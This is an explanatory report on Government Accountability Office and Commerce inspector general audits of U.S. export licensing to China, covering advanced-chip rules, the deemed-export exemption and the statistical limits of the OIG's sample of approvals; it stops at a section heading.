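# Government Accountability Office and inspector general reviews of export licensing to China

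## How export licensing to China works and who audits it

Export controls are rules that require a company to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS drafts the rules, decides on license applications and polices the exports afterward. The State Department runs a separate system for military items.

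Two auditors have examined how BIS does this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit agency. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is an independent auditor within BIS's parent department.

An item sold to a commercial buyer in China may end up in military use, because the Chinese government is removing the barriers that separate civilian research and industry from the armed forces, a strategy known as military-civil fusion. Advanced chips are the clearest case, since they power artificial intelligence, whose uses include medical diagnosis and the modeling of nuclear explosions, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the U.S. effort to tighten chip controls on China to 2018. The Commerce Department OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk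 of Threats* (2024) reports that BIS decided 189,814 applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, of which 24,048 were for exports to China. (A federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends.) The regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China.

### From application to decision

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which exports need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and how officials judge applications. A license permits an exporter to send specified items to specified parties for a specified use. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use.

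Sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called an export control classification number. Basic commercial goods generally do not need a license unless they are going to an embargoed destination or a prohibited buyer, or are meant for a prohibited use. Some listed items can also be exported without an individual license under a license exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set terms. Since October 2022, a series of BIS rules has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to China.

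An American company that wants to sell a listed chip to a buyer in Shanghai applies to BIS, describing the item, quantity, unit price, parties and intended use. A licensing officer then carries out eight reviews, which the Commerce Department OIG listed from BIS's operating procedures. The officer confirms that the application is complete, validates the names and addresses, checks that the classification number fits the item, compares the stated use with the product's usual use in industry, and verifies that the buyer is allowed to receive it. The officer also considers any recommendation from BIS's enforcement staff, refers the application to other agencies with authority to review it, and submits the result to a senior licensing officer for approval.

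The other agencies, called the reviewing agencies, are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They may review any application but can choose not to see certain types. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), each agency separately recommends approving the application, denying it, or returning it without action. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process that can end with the President. A 1995 executive order gives BIS 90 days from registering an application to issue a decision or refer it to the President.

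For some exports, the EAR set a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses the application unless the applicant overcomes the presumption with sufficient justification and evidence. For others, they require case-by-case review, which starts with no presumption for or against approval. Officials examine the facts of each case under both policies, but the burden of persuasion differs. A change from one policy to the other can therefore alter the outcome for the same chip and buyer, even if the list of items that need a license stays the same.

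BIS records the final decision. A return without action usually means that the application lacked information or contained errors, and the exporter can correct it and file again. An approval often comes with restrictions called license conditions, many of which a reviewing agency requested. A condition might restrict who the buyer can transfer a technology to. BIS is responsible for monitoring whether the exporter and buyer comply with the conditions.

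### Checks on the buyer

The main tool for that monitoring is the end-use check, a visit to the foreign buyer. BIS can visit before shipment, in a pre-license check, to establish that the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, in a post-shipment verification, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the exporter declared. It may also check controlled items exported without a license, such as those shipped under a license exception. Most shipments are never checked, so BIS's choice of which ones to check matters a good deal.

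The Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) divides BIS's checks on shipments into five steps. Export compliance specialists and export control officers do most of the work. First, the specialists, who are analysts, search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments and propose checks for approval. Second, the specialist notifies the foreign government or company, and the visiting staff arrange a date with the U.S. embassy and the host government. Third, the visitor inspects the goods at their destination, collects evidence and sends a report to the specialist. The visitor is usually an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, though special agents and other BIS teams also make visits. Fourth, the specialist enters the results and a recommended rating in IMS-R, the BIS case management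 system, and a supervisor settles the rating and closes the check. The fifth step is follow-up.

A check can receive one of three ratings. A favorable rating means the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user or place. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate, nobody could find the company, or the item's location remained unclear. Because an unverified rating does not prove wrongdoing, BIS keeps it separate from an unfavorable one, although both call for further action.

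That action mostly consists of opening an investigation or putting names on lists, and three lists recur in the audits:

- The Entity List is public and has the heaviest consequences. It names foreign parties that the government believes to be involved in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved, and exports to them are subject to extra license requirements. A committee that Commerce chairs, with Defense, Energy, State and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on it.
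- The Unverified List, also public, names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check.
- The Watch List is internal to BIS. It flags a party for closer screening when that party's name turns up in a later license application.

After an unfavorable or unverified check, the specialist is supposed to add the parties to the Watch List. If the check was unfavorable, the specialist is also supposed to open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that may grow into a criminal or administrative case. If it was unverified, the specialist may also nominate the parties for the Unverified List.

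If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an employee who is a Chinese national, the EAR treat the disclosure as an export to China, even though nothing has been shipped. This is called a deemed export. The destination country is determined by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the disclosure requires a license, the employer must obtain it beforehand.

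### GAO and the Office of Inspector General

GAO describes itself as the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress". Members of Congress ask it questions, and it addresses its reports to them. It can review several departments at once, which is useful here because BIS shares licensing decisions with three other departments. For its June 2025 report, GAO interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. For its December 2024 report on the chip rules, it also went to Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury. Separately from its audits, GAO issues legal decisions. The law firm Pillsbury has described one on BIS's stated policy of not enforcing a January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights.

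The Commerce Department OIG works under the Inspector General Act of 1978 and a departmental order, and can choose its own subjects. It sends its reports to the leadership of BIS and publishes them. Much of its evidence comes from the application records that BIS licensing officers keep and from BIS's records of end-use checks in IMS-R. BIS sees a draft first and may comment on it. BIS may also ask the OIG to withhold sensitive passages from the public version, as it did for the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). When the OIG finds a serious risk during an audit, it can send a management alert without waiting for the final report, as it did in October 2023 over deemed exports of chip technology.

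The GAO reports of 2024 and 2025 and the Commerce Department OIG's China audits of 2024 and 2026 all follow generally accepted government auditing standards, which require enough appropriate evidence to give a reasonable basis for the findings. In its May 2026 audit, the OIG also compared BIS's record-keeping with GAO's standards for internal control, the procedures an agency uses to make sure that staff do what they are supposed to do. The OIG's older reviews include inspections, such as the *Annual Follow-Up Report on Previous Export Control Recommendations* (2001), which are meant to give managers quick information about operations and follow separate standards.

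These are performance audits, which mostly examine how an agency runs a program rather than the merits of the policy. GAO wrote in December 2024 that it had not assessed whether the chip rules achieve their objectives. The Commerce Department OIG likewise declined to judge BIS's decision to exempt certain deemed exports from the chip license requirements, and examined only the resulting risks. A favorable audit is therefore evidence that BIS followed its rules in the cases tested, but not that the rules keep chips from the Chinese military.

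Neither GAO nor the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) can compel BIS to act on a recommendation. GAO addresses its recommendations to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department can agree or refuse. After an OIG report, a departmental order requires BIS to submit an action plan within 60 days, but BIS can still reject recommendations. When it rejected one of the six in the May 2026 audit, the OIG could only ask it to reconsider. Refusals are not always final. BIS officials first declined to write the plan that the OIG suggested in its October 2023 alert, but in August 2024 they accepted a formal recommendation to take proactive steps against the same risk. In *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), Parisa Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, argues that such findings often lead agencies to tighten enforcement.

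### Who asked for the audits

Inspectors general were reviewing export licensing well before the chip rules. Mancuso (2000), in *The National Security Implications of Export Controls and the Export Administration Act*, told a Senate committee about a review by teams from six agencies, which the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs had requested. The teams reported in June 1999.

Congress then made such work mandatory for some years. Section 1402 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000, which became law in October 1999, required the President to report to Congress each year from 2000 to 2007 on transfers of technology with military uses to countries and organizations of concern. It also required yearly reviews by inspectors general, due by March 30. An Energy Department inspection report lists the inspectors general of Energy, Commerce, Defense and State as responsible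 for the reviews; the Commerce Department OIG adds those of the Treasury and the CIA. An amendment required them to report on the status of their earlier recommendations as well. The subject changed from year to year. The reviews covered deemed exports in 2000 and automated export control systems in 2002. *Interagency Review of Foreign National Access to Export-Controlled Technology* (2004), by the Offices of Inspector General of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the CIA, covered foreign nationals' access to controlled technology.

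GAO's reports of December 2024 and June 2025 followed requests from senators. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, led a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 chip rule as amended in 2023, including cooperation among agencies and with allies and the effect on American companies, by December 1, 2024. GAO published its report on December 2, addressed to the two of them and to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. It covered how BIS had developed and implemented the rules and how companies were complying, which is narrower than the study Hassan and Romney had requested. GAO said at the time that it would issue two more reports, one on enforcement of the chip rules and work with foreign partners, and the other on BIS's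 processes and resources. The June 2025 report covers BIS's processes and resources and responds to a request from Schumer alone, by then the minority leader.

The Commerce Department OIG began its recent work on China on its own initiative, not at a senator's request. It calls its September 2024 report a "self-initiated performance audit". The June 2026 report came out of an audit of enforcement toward China that the OIG announced to BIS in a memorandum of July 8, 2024, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2024). The OIG split that audit into two parts, and the June 2026 report covers whether BIS carried out post-shipment verifications on time and acted on the results. The other part concerns how BIS picks restricted items for verification, and the OIG said it would report separately if it had findings there.

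The May 2026 audit, which the OIG also began on its own initiative, concerned Russia and Belarus. It is relevant to China because the June report refers readers to it for how BIS selects shipments, and because it revisits problems from a March 2020 OIG audit of end-use checks.

The periods the auditors covered limit what their work can show about recent licenses. The OIG's sample of approved applications ends in September 2022, and its sample of post-shipment verifications for China ends in September 2024. Both samples predate BIS's approval of sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China in August 2025.

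| Report | Date | Who asked | Period covered | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department OIG, OIG-24-001-M (management alert) | October 2023 | OIG's own initiative | Exemption in force from October 2022 | What risk follows from exempting deemed exports from the chip license requirements? |
| Commerce Department OIG, OIG-24-036-A | September 2024 | OIG's own initiative | Fiscal 2018–2022 | Do BIS's actions, above all its license approvals, reduce the risk from military-civil fusion? |
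| GAO, GAO-25-107386 | December 2024 | Schumer, Hassan, Romney | Chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 | How did BIS develop and implement the rules, and how are companies complying? |
| GAO, GAO-25-107431 | June 2025 | Schumer | Fiscal 2013–2024 for funding and staff | Does BIS plan its workforce, and does it share information with the reviewing agencies? |
| Commerce Department OIG, OIG-26-019-A | May 2026 | OIG's own initiative | Fiscal 2022–2023 | How does BIS detect violations of the Russia and Belarus controls? |
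| Commerce Department OIG, OIG-26-021-A | June 2026 | OIG's own initiative | Fiscal 2020–2024 | Does BIS complete post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time and act on the results? |

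## Deciding which chips and technology need a license

BIS decides in advance, by rule, which exports need a license, and licensing officers review only those. For advanced chips, it did so mainly in three rules, one issued in October 2022 and two in October 2023. The audit covering these rules, GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (GAO-25-107386, December 2024), is mostly descriptive. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) was more critical. It examined the fact that the rules do not require an American company to get a license before showing controlled chip technology to a Chinese employee in the United States.

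### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first rule in the spring of 2022, using public comments that BIS had collected in 2018 and information from the National Security Council. In September 2022 the National Security Advisor said that the United States had long used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies, but that the new strategy was to keep as large a lead as possible. BIS described those remarks as a preview of the October rule.

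The rule's most direct restriction on exports to China is a set of technical thresholds that BIS added to the Commerce Control List. A chip that exceeds them needs a license. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) lists the four new entries: 3A090 for chips above the performance thresholds, 3B090 for chipmaking equipment, 4A090 for computers and components that contain such chips, and 4D090 for the related software.

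Other controls depend on how the buyer plans to use the item. A less advanced item may still need a license if it is intended for a supercomputer in China, or for developing or producing advanced chips or the equipment to make them. Exporters have to find out the intended use themselves. BIS told GAO that the Entity List does not name every party of concern, so checking a buyer against the list is not enough.

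The rule also requires "U.S. persons" to get a license for certain activities that could support the production of advanced chips for military programs. U.S. persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer at a Chinese chip plant may therefore need a license even if none of the plant's equipment is American. BIS's reason was that military-civil fusion can leave the engineer unable to tell whether the work serves a civilian or a military purpose. The requirement applies even when the exact end use is unknown.

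Two further controls, known as "foreign direct product" controls, cover goods that have never been in the United States. They apply to certain items that a foreign manufacturer made with specified American technology or software. They also apply if the plant or one of its major components is the direct product of such technology or software. A chip made in a foreign factory with American-designed machinery can need a BIS license before it goes to China. The 2022 rule also widened similar controls on sales to certain companies on the Entity List. BIS added 13 Chinese companies from the chip industry to that list in October 2023.

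BIS reviews most applications under these controls with a presumption of denial. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the 2022 rule, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, describes an exception for facilities owned by companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. Shipments to those facilities still need a license, but BIS reviews the applications case by case.

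The 2023 rules adjusted this structure, partly in response to public comments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, one of them extended the license requirements for chipmaking equipment, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. By September 2024, BIS had also issued nine smaller rules it considered pertinent to the main three, and 16 others that added Chinese parties to its public lists or removed them.

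### Exceptions and redesigned chips

BIS also created three license exceptions, two to limit supply chain disruption and one to encourage cooperation with countries that have similar controls. Only one of the three allows exports to China.

The Notified Advanced Computing process dates from October 2023 and covers certain advanced chips going to Macau and to countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. The exporter submits a notification through BIS's licensing website, and BIS has up to 25 days to say whether the export may go ahead without a license. BIS officials told GAO that they had received 66 notifications since the process began. GAO did not report how many BIS cleared or how many chips they covered. The only evidence on outcomes comes from two of GAO's interviewees, who said that BIS had approved none of their notifications and that they then had to apply for ordinary licenses.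 Two accounts are too few to estimate an approval rate, but they suggest that BIS was not approving notifications automatically.

The Advanced Computing Authorized exception, created in 2024, requires no notification. An exporter who meets the terms marks the export with the exception's name and ships it, and BIS relies on the threat of enforcement to deter misuse. The exception does not cover items designed or marketed for data centers, or exports to China, Macau or companies based in either. The third exception, Implemented Export Controls, covers certain items, including some chipmaking equipment, going to countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

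Some companies kept their sales by changing their chips. BIS and an industry association told GAO that companies had designed new chips in response to the rules. According to BIS, the companies lowered the chips' performance slightly so that they would not require a license.

This was legal, and a redesigned chip never entered the licensing process unless one of the controls on uses or buyers applied. Without a license application, no licensing officer examined the buyer beforehand, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State had no say, and BIS could not attach conditions to the sale. Whether the rules failed depends on whether the slightly slower chips were still good enough for the uses BIS wanted to prevent. GAO did not examine that question, name the chips or report how many went to China. BIS officials said they planned to update the rules periodically to match advancing technology.

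### What companies told GAO

GAO worked on the report from February to December 2024. For the part about companies, it analyzed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments on the three rules. It also interviewed representatives of four companies in the advanced chip industry, one outside counsel hired by companies, and two industry associations. It chose the companies using criteria such as whether they made or sold a product the rules targeted or had commented on the rules.

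This method is good for finding out what companies objected to, but it cannot establish how common each problem was. A company that evades the rules is also unlikely to say so in a public comment or to a government auditor. Another weakness is that GAO worked from summaries written by the agency whose rules the commenters were criticizing.

GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories:

| Problem | What companies reported |
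|---|---|
| Breadth | The rules covered more technology than national security required, including older generations of chips. |
| Clarity | Some control list entries were unclear, for example on whether an appliance counts as a computer. |
| Complexity | Two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. |
| Cost | Companies had to hire staff and pay outside lawyers. |
| Coordination with industry | BIS consulted too little before the October 2022 rule and answered questions late. |
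| Coordination with other countries | Some partner countries had similar but not identical rules, and others had none. |
| Time to prepare | BIS could enforce the rules before companies had time to understand them or comment. |
| Lost business | Some companies stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed. |
| Lost competitiveness | Foreign companies replaced American products in their supply chains. |
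| Supply chains | Some companies had thousands of suppliers, each with its own reading of the rules. |

The interviewees did not agree on which of these mattered most. Two companies said that poor coordination with other countries hurt sellers of chipmaking equipment more than chip designers, because the equipment companies have foreign competitors that may not be subject to the same controls. Clarity and complexity are probably the most important items in the table for keeping chips away from the Chinese military, since an exporter who misreads a rule may ship something without the license it needed. Some interviewees also complained that after they applied for a license, BIS did not tell them clearly or promptly where the application stood.

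The complaint about time stems from BIS's decision to issue all three as interim final rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends. BIS did this so that buyers could not stockpile chips while the government deliberated. As a result, it heard most objections after the rules were already binding. It answered comments on the October 2022 rule a year later, and in October 2024 it was still reviewing some comments on the 2023 rules.

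GAO identified six kinds of action BIS had taken in response to the complaints, including answers to frequently asked questions, industry briefings and a simpler way of calculating a chip's performance. Some interviewees agreed that BIS had improved, but they wanted it to go back to proposing rules before enforcing them. GAO reported conflicting accounts of consultation and did not decide between them. Companies said BIS had not consulted them adequately before October 2022, while BIS pointed to its work with an advisory committee that includes industry representatives.

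BIS officials also told GAO that companies were generally complying with the rules by submitting license applications. GAO did not test this against shipping records. Applications are poor evidence of compliance because they don't show the exports that matter most, which are those made without applying for a required license.

GAO made no recommendations, but it stated that it had not assessed whether the rules were achieving their objectives, so the lack of recommendations does not mean that it tested the controls and found nothing to fix. The report contains no evidence on whether Chinese buyers ended up with fewer advanced chips, although its subtitle, "Commerce Implemented Advanced Semiconductor Rules and Took Steps to Address Compliance Challenges", could easily be read as approval. Neither supporters nor critics of the rules can therefore rely on the report to show whether the rules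 reduced Chinese buyers' access to those chips.

### Changes after GAO's review

The report was also soon out of date. On December 5, 2024, three days after GAO released it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) published a rule that added new foreign direct product controls and restricted certain high-bandwidth memory, which is important for advanced computing. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide license requirement on certain advanced chips. That May, under a new administration, BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.

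In the May 2026 decision mentioned earlier, GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. Pillsbury read the decision to mean that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS was not enforcing the rule, as it had publicly said, but the license requirement still appeared in the regulations.

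Amid this uncertainty, BIS issued guidance that chips going to companies based in China, or owned by a parent company there, need a license even if the recipient is in another country (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule mainly about overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

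### The exemption for deemed exports

The October 2022 rule covered technology and software for advanced chips and supercomputers as well as the hardware. Normally that would have extended the license requirement to deemed exports, but BIS exempted them. Wilson Sonsini explained at the time that Chinese nationals in the United States and most third countries would not need a BIS license to work with technology or source code related to the newly controlled items.

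Under the exemption, a chip design company in California can give a Chinese engineer access to controlled design files without a license. If the engineer then sends the files to Shanghai, that is an ordinary export of controlled technology to China, which is illegal without a license. The OIG was concerned that the exemption put more people in a position to make the illegal transfer, while BIS knew little about how well companies guarded against it.

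If the company had needed a license, BIS would have received the information it uses to judge whether the engineer was a suitable recipient. Instead, BIS officials told the OIG they relied in part on companies' internal procedures for tracking which foreign nationals had access to what. They argued that companies have strong reason to be careful, because a leak could threaten the business and lead to prosecution. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. But BIS did not check whether the companies' procedures worked. In its alert of October 4, 2023 (OIG-24-001-M), the OIG said BIS should consider developing a plan to reduce the risk.

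The alert cited earlier GAO reviews. In 2002, GAO recommended that Commerce monitor whether companies, universities and agencies obeyed the security conditions in their deemed export licenses, and in 2011 it found that Commerce still had no program for doing so. In 2022, GAO reported that BIS had not fully assessed which universities were most at risk of leaking sensitive technology. A senior BIS official told the OIG that BIS had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the OIG did not verify this. BIS cannot monitor releases under the exemption in the way GAO recommended in 2002, because releases without licenses have no license conditions.

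The alert gives little evidence of actual harm. It cites no case in which a Chinese national sent exempted technology to China, and it does not estimate how many people have access to such technology. The lack of an estimate is partly due to the exemption, because without license applications BIS has no licensing records from which to count these people.

### BIS's reasons and the stalled plan

BIS discussed the issue with the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the exemption. Officials told the Commerce Department OIG that the national security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully transfer technology. The statute behind the regulations gives this argument some support. It treats American leadership in science and technology as a national security requirement and directs the government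 to consider that leadership when imposing controls.

Within two weeks of the alert, BIS invited public comments on the exemption as part of its October 2023 rules. Commenters generally supported the exemption, writing that a license requirement would interfere with recruitment, force out experienced employees and disrupt project planning. BIS kept the exemption. It told the OIG that it did not intend to write a mitigation plan, citing the comments and its original policy reasons.

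In its September 2024 audit (OIG-24-036-A), the Commerce Department OIG replied that the comments were mainly about whether deemed exports should need a license, which is what BIS had asked the public. BIS had not asked about the merits or feasibility of a mitigation plan. The OIG was right, because a company can want to hire Chinese engineers without waiting for a license and still accept a measure such as an occasional BIS review of how it restricts access to its files.

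Based on a sample, the same audit found BIS's approval of ordinary licenses for China adequate. Its one recommendation, on the exemption, was that BIS take steps, such as a comprehensive mitigation plan, to minimize the risk of unauthorized release to China. In its written reply of August 6, 2024, BIS described planned outreach to companies but did not say whether it agreed with the recommendation. The OIG asked, and BIS agreed by email a week later.

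BIS also wanted the draft to mention that the State Department screens visa applicants for the risk of illicit technology transfer, and that a deemed export license would not stop an employee determined to break the law. The second point is fair, since a license controls who gets access but does little to control what they do afterward. That is also a reason to look at the safeguards inside companies, which is what the OIG was asking for.

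The OIG rejected most of the proposed edits because they came without a rationale, fell outside the audit's scope, or changed wording it considered appropriate. It welcomed the outreach, though seminars that explain the rules don't show BIS whether companies follow them. The OIG pointed out that BIS still had no program for assessing companies' internal controls, and argued that companies might become less vigilant without one.

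BIS submitted an action plan on November 25, 2024, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (OIG) met with BIS to discuss it in January and March 2025. The OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (September 2025) listed the recommendation as unresolved, with further work on hold while BIS assessed how the administration's America First trade policy would affect its decisions on deemed exports.

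The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), dated March, gives the same explanation as six months earlier. More than a year and a half after accepting the recommendation, BIS had neither settled the policy nor agreed a plan with the OIG. Every other unresolved recommendation in the report comes from a review issued in June 2025 or later. Neither semiannual entry mentions the outreach that BIS had said it was planning. BIS may not need much of a mitigation plan if it eventually ends the exemption, but if it keeps the exemption, it will face the same risk that the OIG described in 2023.

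## Deciding a license application

The audits' most favorable finding is in the Commerce Department OIG's September 2024 report (OIG-24-036-A), which examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The OIG found that licensing officers had approved none of the 76 contrary to the regulations. It concluded that the approval process adequately reduced the risk of BIS inappropriately approving items that could support China's military. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the auditors looked for in each file and how well the 76 applications represent the other 17,725.

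### How the auditors tested the eight reviews

The auditors worked remotely from October 2022 to July 2024. For each sampled application, they took the record from BIS's licensing database, interviewed the officer who had decided the application, and checked each of the eight reviews the officer was supposed to do.

| Review | What the auditors checked |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Five fields contained data: item description, classification number, end use, quantity and unit price. |
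| Parties | Each company or person named had a "party code", which BIS's enforcement staff assign and which indicates a validated name and address. |
| Classification | The item matched the Commerce Control List's description for its classification number. |
| End use | The stated use was consistent with how industry generally uses the item. |
| End user | A search of the Consolidated Screening List, which names parties under U.S. export restrictions, showed that each end user could receive the item. |
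| Enforcement recommendation | The officer's recommendation was consistent with that of BIS's enforcement staff. |
| Other agencies | The officer had referred the application to every agency that had to review it. |
| Second signature | A senior licensing officer had reviewed the application. |

The auditors made the comparison themselves for classification, end use and end users. For some of the other reviews, they looked for evidence that BIS had done the review. For example, a party code shows that enforcement staff had validated an address, but the OIG did not describe checking any address independently.

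The OIG cites the April 2023 edition of BIS's operating procedures, which is newer than every approval in the sample, and does not report whether earlier editions differed. This is a small weakness, because the main finding is about compliance with the regulations.

### What 76 files can show

The OIG reported its result at a 90 percent confidence level with a margin of error of zero percentage points. Taken literally, that would mean there was no uncertainty about the thousands of files the auditors did not review.

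The zero probably comes from the usual formula for a margin of error, which multiplies a constant by the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of failures in the sample and n is the number of files sampled. If the sample contains no failures, p is zero and so is the margin, whether the auditors read 76 files or five.

It is more useful to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If a share π of all approvals were improper, the chance of drawing n proper files in a row would be (1 − π)^n. Setting that chance equal to a small probability a, and solving for π, gives the upper limit:

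1 − a^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

With n = 76, the one-sided limit at 90 percent confidence (a = 0.10) is 3.0 percent, or about 530 of the 17,801 approvals. At 95 percent confidence (a = 0.05), it is 3.9 percent, or about 690. These limits are not estimates of how many improper approvals BIS made, and the true number could be zero.

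The same arithmetic gives the chance that the auditors would have found nothing at various true failure rates:

| True share of improper approvals | Number among 17,801 | Chance that 76 random files include none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89 | 68% |
| 1% | 178 | 47% |
| 3% | 534 | 10% |
| 5% | 890 | 2% |

The sample is therefore good evidence that failure was not widespread, but it could easily have missed occasional failures. The OIG designed it for a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether a process broadly works. To bring the 95 percent limit on the failure rate below 1 percent, the OIG would have needed about 300 files without a failure. Occasional failures could matter because a BIS license is generally valid for four years and may cover a sensitive item.

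These figures treat the 76 files as a simple random sample, but the OIG drew a stratified one. It took extra approvals for Hong Kong and for shipments to several possible countries including China, then weighted the results. That left fewer files for ordinary exports to mainland China. If 50 of the 76 files were for such exports, for example, the 90 percent limit for that group alone would be 4.5 percent. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact limit because the OIG did not publish the split, but the limit is probably somewhat higher than the simple formula gives.

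### Following the procedure and making a sound decision

Suppose a Chinese company with no known military ties orders an American sensor and says it will use it in factory automation. The form is complete, the classification is correct, the stated use is normal, the company is on no restricted list, and the other agencies have seen the application. The file would pass the auditors' tests even if the company planned to give the sensor to a weapons laboratory, because comparing a stated use with industry practice can expose a false claim only if the claim is implausible.

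BIS tries to judge whether a buyer will divert an item. Kendler (2023), then the assistant secretary in charge of BIS licensing, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the risk of diversion was one of the primary factors in reviewing an application, and that officials consulted both public information and intelligence. The OIG did not describe any test of whether officers judged that risk correctly. Such a test would have required auditors to re-examine the intelligence or find out what happened to the goods after they arrived.

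Searching the restricted-party list is also a limited check on a buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee cites a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military. Only 8 percent of them were on U.S. export control and sanctions lists.

In its comments on the draft report, BIS asked the OIG to add to its description of the end-use review that officers also verify "that no prohibited end uses are involved". The OIG left this out of the final report. The auditors' published test covered only consistency with normal industry use, so it does not show whether officers also checked for prohibited end uses.

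The auditors also sampled only approvals. They examined none of the roughly 6,200 applications for China that BIS decided but did not approve in those five years, so they could not tell whether officers had refused sales that the regulations allowed or had treated similar applications differently.

The sample also predates the first chip rule, issued in October 2022, so it includes no decisions made under the presumption of denial that now applies to many advanced chip exports.

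In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) argued that critics of an approval should object to the licensing policy rather than the decision if officials understood the facts correctly and followed the regulations. Wolf, by then a trade lawyer, had held Kendler's job in the Obama administration. In its audit, the OIG took the policy as given, while the House committee asked whether the policy was sound.

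### The House committee's criticism

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the committee's review of BIS on December 7, 2023. He had determined that BIS enabled a "virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies under Communist Party control, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023).

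The committee's argument starts from military-civil fusion. Chinese law may require a company to give its technology to the government even when American law forbids it, so a buyer's promise of civilian use is worth little. The committee wanted licensing officials to presume that every Chinese buyer would divert technology to military or surveillance uses. It argued that BIS's approval rates implied the opposite presumption, and offered several figures:

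- In 2020, nearly 98 percent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a license. BIS denied 2 percent of the applications for software and technology.
- In 2021, BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications to export listed items to China. As of August that year, the government was approving more than 95 percent of requests for items controlled for national security reasons.
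- From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved $60 billion worth of licenses involving Huawei, the telecommunications company, and $40 billion involving SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Both were on the Entity List.
- From January to March 2022, BIS approved more than $23 billion worth of licenses involving Chinese companies on that list and denied 8 percent of the applications.

The 2020 figures come from the Congressional Research Service. Both 2021 percentages come from a paper by Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department analyst who spent nearly 14 years in the office that reviews export licenses. He was also one of the sharpest critics of the licensing process, and the committee did not reproduce the data behind his percentages.

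The committee's best point is that the regulations contained a "general policy of approval" for items controlled for national security reasons when a Chinese buyer claimed civilian status. An officer who approved such a sale was following the rules, and the OIG would have counted the decision as a success. The committee recommended replacing this with a policy of denial for all such items going to China.

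The committee also objected that neither the statute nor the regulations define "presumption of denial". In one case, according to committee staff, agencies approved an export of controlled technology to a company that had been placed on the Entity List for its role in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense had argued that the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. The committee wanted the phrase to mean denial "essentially in every instance". Without a definition, auditors also have no firm standard for judging whether an officer set the presumption aside too easily.

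Some of the committee's other examples concern which exports needed a license rather than how BIS decided applications. The committee pointed out that American chips had reached China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, but did not say that BIS had licensed them. It also noted that graphics processors, the chips used for much AI work, faced no export controls for China before October 2022.

### What the approval rates mean

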